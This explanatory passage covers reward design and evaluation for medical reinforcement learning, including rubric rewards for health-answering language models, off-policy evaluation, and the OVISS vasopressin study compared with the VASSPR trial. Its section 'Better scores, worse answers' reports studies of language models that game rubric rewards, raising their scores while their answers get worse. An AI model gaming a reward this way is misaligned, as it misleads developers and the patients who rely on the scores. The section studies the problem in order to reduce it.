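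The preferences could also come from patients. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, a 2026 simulation study, describes earlier methods that fit treatment to how a patient weighs, for example, survival against quality of life. Its own method explicitly models conflicting preferences from patients and providers.

### From a physician's checklist to a reward

A similar problem arises for language models that answer medical questions, because a question about chest pain can have many good answers. HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and scores answers using rubrics, which are lists of criteria. Physicians wrote the criteria, each worth between −10 and +10 points, and a language model checks which ones an answer meets.

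Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such checklists into a training signal. For an answer to a given question, the reward is

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if not, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common pitfall.

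An invented rubric for a message about crushing chest pain might have four criteria:

- **Essential:** tells the person to call an ambulance.
- **Important:** asks about breathlessness.
- **Optional:** explains possible causes.
- **Pitfall:** avoids dismissing the pain as indigestion.

An answer that only tells the person to call an ambulance, and doesn't mention indigestion, scores 1.9 / 2.9, or 0.66. An answer that never mentions an ambulance but meets the other three criteria gets the same score. Few physicians would call those answers equally good. Each weight looks reasonable on its own, but an important criterion and an optional one add up to the same weight as an essential one.

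During training, the model writes 16 answers to each question, a second language model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Unlike a vasopressor policy, a language model can try new answers during training without risk to patients, so the rare treatments and missing counterfactuals in hospital records are not an obstacle.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without fixed weights, in which the judging model reads all the criteria and gives one score from 1 to 10. This version did best overall. Developers no longer have to choose the weights, but they also can't inspect how the judging model trades the criteria off against each other.

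In one experiment they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested it on 1,000 others.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a language model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
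| Rubric written by a language model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Supervised learning with expert answers as labels (the first row) did worst. This is some evidence for using rewards, but the comparison isn't neutral because HealthBench itself scores answers by rubric. The physicians' rubrics did no better than those a language model derived from reference answers. Rubrics written without a reference answer had almost no advantage over rating responses directly against a reference answer.

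Developers have since put more effort into the criteria. *ClinAlign* (2026) used 7,034 medical questions to compare automatically drafted rubrics with physician-revised versions and with rubrics derived from general health principles. *ConRub-Med* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on consensus rubrics and raised its score on HealthBench's hard questions by 32.7 points, to about 39%. Two experts each judged 99.3% of the consensus criteria clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of criteria written by a single generator. Two physicians who agree that a criterion is relevant can still disagree about whether it deserves 2 points or 10.

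### Better scores, worse answers

A rubric is a proxy, so training a model to satisfy it can worsen qualities it leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined a medical training run in which a strong language model checked answers against the rubric. The researchers had three leading models compare the trained model's answers with those it gave before training. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the earlier answers on 78.4% when they were not.

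Checking the criteria more carefully doesn't solve this problem, because the trained model could gain points by meeting the listed criteria while its answers got worse on qualities the rubric didn't list, such as precision, relevance and brevity. The result shows that language-model judges can reverse their verdict depending on whether they use the rubric. It doesn't establish what physicians would prefer, since the judges without the rubric were also language models.

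Answers can also get worse on qualities that the rubric does include. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, split rubrics into separate dimensions of quality and found that scores on some dimensions fell systematically as the total rose. One cause is that a dimension with many criteria contributes more to the total than a dimension with few. If ten criteria concern completeness and one concerns safety, a model can raise its total by adding detail even if it loses the safety point. Their remedy compares answers within each dimension separately, which stops dimensions with many criteria from dominating. The number of dimensions and the boundaries between them then affect the trade-off.

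Xia and colleagues extract missing dimensions from overall preference judgements. In their chat, science and medical experiments, this generally gave better answers than training on either kind of reward alone or adding several together. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) also tries to reduce the problem by changing the rubric, and uses a language model to generate the dimensions for its medical experiments. According to its ethics statement, the trained models "are not validated for clinical use".

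### Agreeing on the result but not on the treatment

Supporters of these methods reasonably argue that they do more than move the disagreement, because people can disagree about what to do and still agree about how it turned out. Two doctors may disagree about a vasopressor dose but agree that a patient who recovered and went home did better than one who died. If they disagree only because they expect different effects from the dose, their shared judgement of results is enough to define the reward, and good data can settle what the effects are.

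The agreement figures from the discharge summaries support this for large differences. Clinicians' scores were within one level of each other 99.8% of the time, so if one clinician rates two courses at least two levels apart, another will almost never rank them in the opposite order. The ranking is less certain for courses rated the same or one level apart. Many trade-offs between blood pressure and kidney protection fall into this group, because a survivor with a mild, temporary kidney injury and a survivor who had some low blood pressure might both score 4 or 5.

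Physicians checking individual criteria agreed less. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, nearly all of which had only two raters. HealthBench's developers had reported agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, and found that a language model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

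Much of the agreement in those figures could arise by chance, because physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people who each marked 77% as met at random would disagree 35% of the time, so the observed disagreement of 22.5% corresponds to a κ of about 0.36. That is close to the 0.383 among the Glasgow consultants who rated how ill patients were, so using written criteria did not make judgements much more consistent.

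Physicians can agree about an answer even when medical knowledge doesn't settle the issue. They disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information a doctor would need. When the only uncertainty was in the medicine itself, they disagreed in 13.4%, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions without uncertainty. Part of the reason may be that a criterion can be about whether the answer mentions the uncertainty, and physicians can agree on that without agreeing on a treatment. Differences in strictness explained little of the disagreement, since the identity of the physician accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements.

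However, the physicians judged only whether an answer met each criterion, not how many points each criterion should be worth. Even perfect agreement on this task would therefore leave the trade-offs between criteria untested.

Comparisons between courses have a similar gap, because doctors can rank every result in the same order and still choose different treatments. In this invented example, two doctors agree that good recovery is better than survival on dialysis, which is better than death:

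| Treatment | Good recovery | Survival on dialysis | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| B | 70% | 15% | 15% |

If good recovery is worth 1 and death is worth 0, treatment B is better when survival on dialysis is worth more than about 0.67. A doctor who values it at 0.8 chooses B and one who values it at 0.5 chooses A, even though both would rank any two completed courses the same way.

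The Bradley–Terry model estimates the distance between two results from how often people disagree about which is better. If 73% prefer one result to the other, the gap between their returns is about 1. If everyone prefers good recovery to dialysis and dialysis to death, the comparisons show only that both gaps are large, and the developers' other choices largely determine their relative size. In the discharge-summary study, the margin grows by the same amount for each level, although nobody asked the three clinicians whether the levels were equally spaced. The step from a prolonged death (2) to survival on new dialysis (3) therefore counts the same as the step from partial recovery (4) to good recovery (5).

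Developers could ask clinicians or patients to compare treatments by their risks, as in the table, rather than compare completed courses. Their answers would provide the missing distances, but the two doctors would disagree again.

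## Testing a learned policy when there is no correct answer to compare it with

The easiest way to test a dosing policy is to count how often it chooses the dose the doctor gave. This can't show that the policy improves on doctors, because every improvement counts as a mismatch. Suppose doctors chose the best dose in 70 of 100 decisions. A policy that always chose the best dose would agree with them 70% of the time. A policy that copied all 30 of their mistakes and 40 of their good choices, but chose a worse dose in the other 30 cases, would also score 70%, even though it chose the best dose only 40 times.

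Developers therefore try to estimate how patients would have fared under the new policy, using records of patients whom doctors treated in their own way. This is called off-policy evaluation.

### Reweighting past patients

The most common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients who happened to receive the treatment that the new policy recommends. For each step of a patient's course, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy would give the recorded dose by the probability that doctors would give it in that state. Multiplying these ratios over all the steps gives the patient's weight, ρ. In weighted importance sampling, the policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' returns, G:

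value = (ρ₁G₁ + ρ₂G₂ + …) / (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …)

In the earlier two-step example, half of the 200 patients started on a high dose. The learned policy starts with the high dose and switches to the low dose if the pressure recovers, which no doctor in the records did. Suppose instead that doctors switched 7 of the 70 patients whose pressure recovered on the high dose, and that 6 of those 7 survived. Suppose also that the state includes the current dose.

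| Course of treatment | Patients | Survived | Weight per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, recovered, switched to low | 7 | 6 | (1 / 0.5) × (1 / 0.1) = 20 |
| High, still low, stayed high | 30 | 18 | (1 / 0.5) × (1 / 1) = 2 |
| Any other course | 163 | not used | 0 |

The estimated survival under the policy is (6 × 20 + 18 × 2) / (7 × 20 + 30 × 2), or 78%. About 75% of the patients survived under their doctors' care, so the policy looks slightly better.

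### How few patients count

The estimate would be 88% if one more of the seven switched patients had survived, and 68% if one fewer had. The effective sample size (the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights) is about 14 patients out of 200.

In the original records, where nobody made the switch, only the 30 patients whose pressure stayed low match the policy. The estimate is then 60%, far below the doctors' 74.5%, because it comes only from patients who responded badly to the first dose.

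Matches become rarer as the number of steps grows. If a policy and the doctors agree on half of all steps, independently at each step, one patient in 16,384 matches over 14 steps, roughly the average length of a course in the AI Clinician's training data. Even with 90% agreement at each step, about three patients in a million would match over 120 hourly steps. When only one patient matches, the weighted estimate is that patient's return.

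The probabilities that doctors would choose each treatment are also estimates, because hospitals record only what a doctor did. In the example, doctors switched 10% of the patients who recovered on the high dose. If a model of the doctors' behaviour estimated this figure at 20%, the policy's estimated survival would fall to 74%. If it estimated 5%, estimated survival would rise to 81%.

Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the need for whole courses to match. Nonalgorithmic reports that VentPilot's developers used it for their ventilator policy. It works like fitted Q-iteration, except that the target uses the dose the policy would give next, π(s′), instead of the dose with the highest value:

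y = r + γ × Q(s′, π(s′))

This method estimates survival at 81% on the original two-step records with the current dose left out of the state, compared with 60% from weighted importance sampling. The higher figure depends on joining different patients' courses, which may not be valid here, so neither estimate is a safe basis for treating patients.

### Scores in different units

These methods estimate the return, which depends on the reward even with unlimited matching patients. For the patient with three possible doses, the high dose scored three points higher than the low dose when the reward subtracted 10 points for an AKI, and three points lower when it subtracted 40. Two teams using these rewards could each correctly report that its own policy scores three points higher than the other's.

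Expressing each score as a percentage improvement over clinicians doesn't help, because the clinicians' score is in the same units. The teams would have to estimate outcomes that both accept, such as deaths, kidney injuries and hours of low blood pressure. They could then agree on what each dose does, although they would still disagree about which one to give.

### Patients who match may be healthier

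Many studies add a more intuitive test, which compares the mortality of patients whose treatment resembled the policy's advice with that of patients whose treatment did not. These invented records show how that can go wrong when treatment makes no difference to anyone:

| Patients | Treated as advised | Treated differently |
|---|---|---|
| Stable (10% die) | 80 | 20 |
| Deteriorating (50% die) | 30 | 70 |
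| Deaths, all patients | 23 of 110 (21%) | 37 of 90 (41%) |

Doctors gave stable patients a standard dose and tried something else when patients deteriorated. The policy appears to halve mortality only because it also recommends the standard dose, so the patients whose treatment matched it were the stable ones.

De Nadal's study has a similar imbalance. Patients treated according to the hospital's vasopressin protocol died less often than the others, but 63 of these 98 patients never received vasopressin, which means that their norepinephrine never reached the threshold for starting it. Of the 57 other patients, 38 had reached it. The protocol group therefore contained many more patients with milder shock. De Nadal also warned of time-dependent bias, which adjusting for severity does not remove. A patient's group depends on what happens after admission, and a patient who dies early has less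 time to reach the threshold.

Komorowski and colleagues used the same kind of comparison for the AI Clinician. As in the discharge-summary study, a large gap between the actual and recommended doses may be a sign of deterioration rather than its cause.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman and colleagues, including Komorowski, advised readers of such studies to check whether the algorithm had access to everything that influenced the doctors' decisions, how many patients effectively contributed to the evaluation, and whether the policy would behave as intended on new patients. Few patients may have effectively contributed to the AI Clinician's evaluation, because it often recommended actions that doctors had taken no more than 5% of the time. Each such action that a patient received multiplies that patient's weight in the evaluation by at least 20, so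 two multiply it by at least 400.

Jeter and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?*, looked instead at the treatment the policy proposed for individual patients. This is a useful complement to any average, because a policy with a high estimated value can still recommend something dangerous in a rare state.

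Testing on new records doesn't reveal errors that the developers repeat when they prepare those records. Suppose a patient's MAP is 50 mm Hg at noon, a doctor starts norepinephrine soon afterwards, and the pressure is 75 by four o'clock. A program that averages each four-hour block might record this patient as having a MAP of 66 and receiving norepinephrine. The average includes pressures that the drug had already raised, so a model can learn to associate the drug with patients who seem to barely need it. If the test records use the same averages, the model will do well in testing but fail in real use, where it would have only the measurements from before the decision.

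### OVISS

The Surviving Sepsis Campaign gives no exact point at which to add vasopressin to norepinephrine. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to find one. The study (OVISS) used records of 14,453 adults with septic shock who were already receiving norepinephrine. The researchers trained and tuned the model on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals, held out another 628 from the same hospitals, and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

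At each hour, for up to 120 hours, the model could either start vasopressin or wait. It did not choose a dose. Its information included blood pressure, lactate, the SOFA score, the norepinephrine dose, kidney measurements and the time since shock began. The Bottom Line's *OVISS*, a review on a website that appraises intensive care research, lists the points in the reward:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
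| Death, applied to the final hour | −20 |
| Each hour alive | +1 |
| SOFA score falls over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lactate falls over the next six hours | +1 |
| MAP rises from below 65 to at least 65 over the next four hours | +1 |
| Norepinephrine dose falls over the next four hours | +1 |

The resulting rule recommended far more vasopressin than doctors gave. The table shows the results in the outside hospitals, with medians for the moment when doctors started vasopressin or the rule recommended it.

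| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Hours since shock began | 5 | 4 |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule's estimated value under weighted importance sampling was 31 points higher than the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. In the 628 California patients held out from training, the difference was 15 points, with an interval of −48 to 129.

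The researchers also compared hours when doctors' actions matched the rule with hours when they did not. After adjustment for recorded differences, including those that developed during treatment, a match was associated with lower odds of death (odds ratio 0.81, confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) and about half the odds of needing renal replacement therapy (0.47). It was not associated with any change in the need for a ventilator (1.00).

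### Problems with the OVISS reward

A patient earns hourly points only until their records stop, which happens at recovery from shock, discharge from intensive care or 120 hours. The Bottom Line calculates that a patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies in intensive care after 44 hours, because death deducts 20 points (44 − 20 = 24). Ignoring the other points, a patient still in shock at 120 hours scores 120, five times as much as one who recovers after a day.

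The reward at each step also includes changes over the next several hours, although Q-values already include future rewards. The Bottom Line criticizes this as double counting, and the effect can be large. If a patient's SOFA score falls once and stays down, the same fall is counted at six successive steps because it is within the next six hours at each one. It can therefore add 18 points in total, nearly as many as are deducted for a death.

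Several of the reward's points favour vasopressin almost by design. The drug raises blood pressure, so staff can reduce norepinephrine, and the reward gives points for both. The original SOFA score grades norepinephrine by dose but leaves out vasopressin, so replacing some norepinephrine with vasopressin can lower the score even if the patient has not improved. The reward deducts nothing for using vasopressin. The point for reducing norepinephrine would also have favoured 546C88.

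This may help to explain why the rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of patients. It also makes the 31-point advantage hard to interpret. Kalimouttou and colleagues report a separate advantage for each part of the reward, from 25 points for lactate to 35 for norepinephrine. The five advantages add up to 149 points, not 31, so they must be on a different scale from the total, and there is no obvious way to convert the total into lives saved.

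The conclusion also depended on the reward weights, the time step and the discount factor. The results were no longer statistically significant when the researchers gave every part of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95 changed the odds ratio for death to 0.91, with a confidence interval from 0.79 to 1.11.

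### How strong is the mortality result?

The odds ratio of 0.81 measures deaths rather than points, so it avoids the problem of units. But it compares patients whom doctors chose to treat differently, and the rule differed greatly from what doctors did. At least 6,500 of the 8,884 patients for whom the rule advised vasopressin never received the drug. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule advised it and who did receive it, doctors started it in the advised hour in only 14% of cases.

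Doctors may have held back for reasons that the records lack. The Bottom Line mentions ultrasound scans of the heart and capillary refill time, which is how quickly colour returns to the skin after pressure. The researchers estimated how strong such a missing factor would have to be, using a figure called the E-value. For a common outcome, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Inverting 0.81 first, so that the ratio is above 1, gives an RR of about 1.11, and then

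E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 1.46

An unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it had a risk ratio of 1.46 with both death and following the rule. Risk ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to move the confidence interval to include no effect, making the result statistically insignificant.

These figures are modest for intensive care. In the Japanese study that compared the old and new SOFA scores, mortality among patients with the same new score differed by a factor of 1.8 depending on their old score. Differences in severity that one good score misses can therefore have an association with mortality larger than the E-value, but to confound the comparison they would also have to influence whether doctors followed the rule.

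Kalimouttou and colleagues ran two further checks, using outcomes and treatments that should show no effect. The first tested whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered hour rather than an even-numbered one, and found no clear association. This check can catch some errors in the analysis, but not confounding by severity, because severe illness does not make a patient more likely to die in an odd-numbered hour.

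The second check replaced the learned rule with one that starts vasopressin in every patient two hours after shock begins. Following that rule was not associated with lower mortality (odds ratio 1.10, confidence interval 0.94 to 1.30). The researchers took this as reassurance that their method does not find a benefit for every rule. The result also means their data did not support giving vasopressin early to everyone.

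Some readers still concluded from OVISS that patients do better when vasopressin starts earlier, at much lower norepinephrine doses. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in hospital mortality* quotes one of them, the intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah, who thought OVISS did not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. A randomized trial was already testing the claim about earlier vasopressin when OVISS appeared.

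### A randomized trial of earlier vasopressin

*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes the VASSPR trial, which compared two thresholds for adding fixed-dose vasopressin in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. Nurses started vasopressin when the patient's other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine under the early strategy, or 0.4 µg/kg/min under the late strategy.

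The investigators randomized hospitals instead of patients. Each hospital began with one strategy, chosen at random, and switched strategies every month. Patients stayed in the group they were in when they entered the trial, whatever treatment they then received. A patient's group therefore depended on the hospital and the month, not on how ill a doctor thought the patient was, which removes the main weakness of OVISS. Doctors could still depart from the assigned threshold, which would tend to make the two groups' treatment more alike.

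VASSPR enrolled 3,959 adults between February 2024 and July 2025. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) reports no significant differences between the groups over 28 days. Survival and other measures of recovery were similar, though cardiogenic shock was slightly more common with early vasopressin. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026), a German medical journal's account of the *JAMA* paper, also reports that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. Peltan concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting an expensive infusion that may not be needed.

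A small benefit remains possible. The investigators had planned for about 2,050 patients, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%. With 3,959 patients, the trial had the same chance of detecting a fall of roughly four percentage points, so it could have missed a fall of two. The investigators also expected about 30% of patients never to need as much as 0.1 µg/kg/min. The choice of threshold could not affect those patients, so including them reduces the average effect.

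### Did the trial test the OVISS rule?

The trial tested two fixed thresholds, whereas the OVISS rule combines many measurements and reconsiders the decision every hour. The rule also doesn't always recommend an early start by the trial's standard. The median norepinephrine dose at the advised start was 0.20 µg/kg/min, with an interquartile range of 0.08 to 0.45, which includes both of the trial's thresholds.

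Defenders of OVISS could therefore argue that early vasopressin helps some patients and harms others, and that the rule can tell them apart. There is a little evidence for such differences. Peltan and colleagues cite an earlier randomized trial, VASST, in which adding vasopressin helped only patients with less severe shock. Kalimouttou and colleagues cite the same result in support of their rule, but they give a p-value of 0.10 for the difference between the severity groups, so that difference could easily be due to chance.

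VASSPR still makes a large benefit from the OVISS rule less likely. The rule differs from normal care most obviously in giving vasopressin to nearly three times as many patients, usually at a lower norepinephrine dose. If early vasopressin does little on average, the benefit has to come from choosing the right patients, but the rule chooses 87% of them, so it is not very selective. It would also be surprising if better timing alone halved the odds of renal replacement therapy, because The Bottom Line notes that earlier randomized trials of vasopressin found no significant mortality benefit and little improvement in kidney function. A simpler explanation would be that the patients whose treatment followed the rule were healthier.

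The slight excess of cardiogenic shock also matters for reward design. Vasopressin narrows blood vessels, so the heart has to pump against more resistance, but the OVISS reward has no term for how well the heart is pumping. The organ scores or deaths might reflect any damage to the heart later, but only if it was severe enough.

### Trying a learned policy on patients

A randomized trial of the learned rule would settle more than another analysis of records. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for one before anyone uses the rule at the bedside, and The Bottom Line supports a trial in which a human checks that the decisions are not dangerous. Its review also recommends updating the method before the trial, because fitted Q-iteration did not penalize choices that doctors had never made in a given patient state.

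Researchers have already run randomized trials of reinforcement learning in lower-risk settings. The REINFORCE trial, cited by Kalimouttou and colleagues, used it to personalize messages that encourage patients to take their medication. A badly chosen message does little harm and the program can learn from the response, but a policy for septic shock has to be good enough before clinicians first use it on a patient.

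VASSPR is a practical model for such a trial. Its hospitals built the assigned threshold into the electronic order for vasopressin and took most outcomes from routine records, which made it possible to enrol nearly 4,000 people. A hospital could alternate between usual care and a learned policy in the same way. The investigators would have to keep the policy unchanged throughout, or they could not tell which version produced the results. They would also have to compare patients by assigned strategy, because comparing those whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors ignored it would bring back the confounding that randomization removes.

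Such a trial would need to be large if the policy makes only a modest difference. Investigators would need about 17,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33% to 31%, and more after allowing for similarities between patients in the same hospital.

The investigators also have to choose the outcomes before seeing any results, since a trial that measures 20 of them will probably show an apparent benefit in at least one by chance. Peltan and colleagues registered VASSPR before enrolling the first patient. They named death from any cause within 28 days as the main outcome, and days alive without renal replacement therapy as the most important secondary one. Because a patient who dies on the first day needs no further dialysis, they scored any death within 28 days as −1 on the second measure, below the worst possible score for a survivor.

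The main outcome in a trial of a learned policy should not be the reward. Otherwise, a policy that scores well because of a flaw in the reward would pass the trial for the same reason it passed off-policy evaluation. The trial should also count harms that the reward leaves out. For vasopressin, these include cardiogenic shock, atrial fibrillation and loss of blood flow to the fingers or gut. In de Nadal's study, atrial fibrillation developed in 9 of the 19 patients who received vasopressin before the threshold, compared with 5 of the 38 from whom staff withheld it after the threshold. The groups are small and doctors chose who got the drug, so this difference is only a reason to look for the effect in a randomized trial.

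Investigators testing a policy for blood pressure during surgery would also need a rule for mixed results. They could decide in advance that the policy succeeds if it reduces kidney injuries without raising deaths or heart damage by more than a stated margin. Suppose it prevented five kidney injuries per 1,000 operations but caused two more cases of heart damage. A large enough trial could measure both effects accurately, but whether the policy passed would depend on the margin for heart damage, which the investigators would have to set by judging how many kidney injuries are as bad as one case of heart damage.
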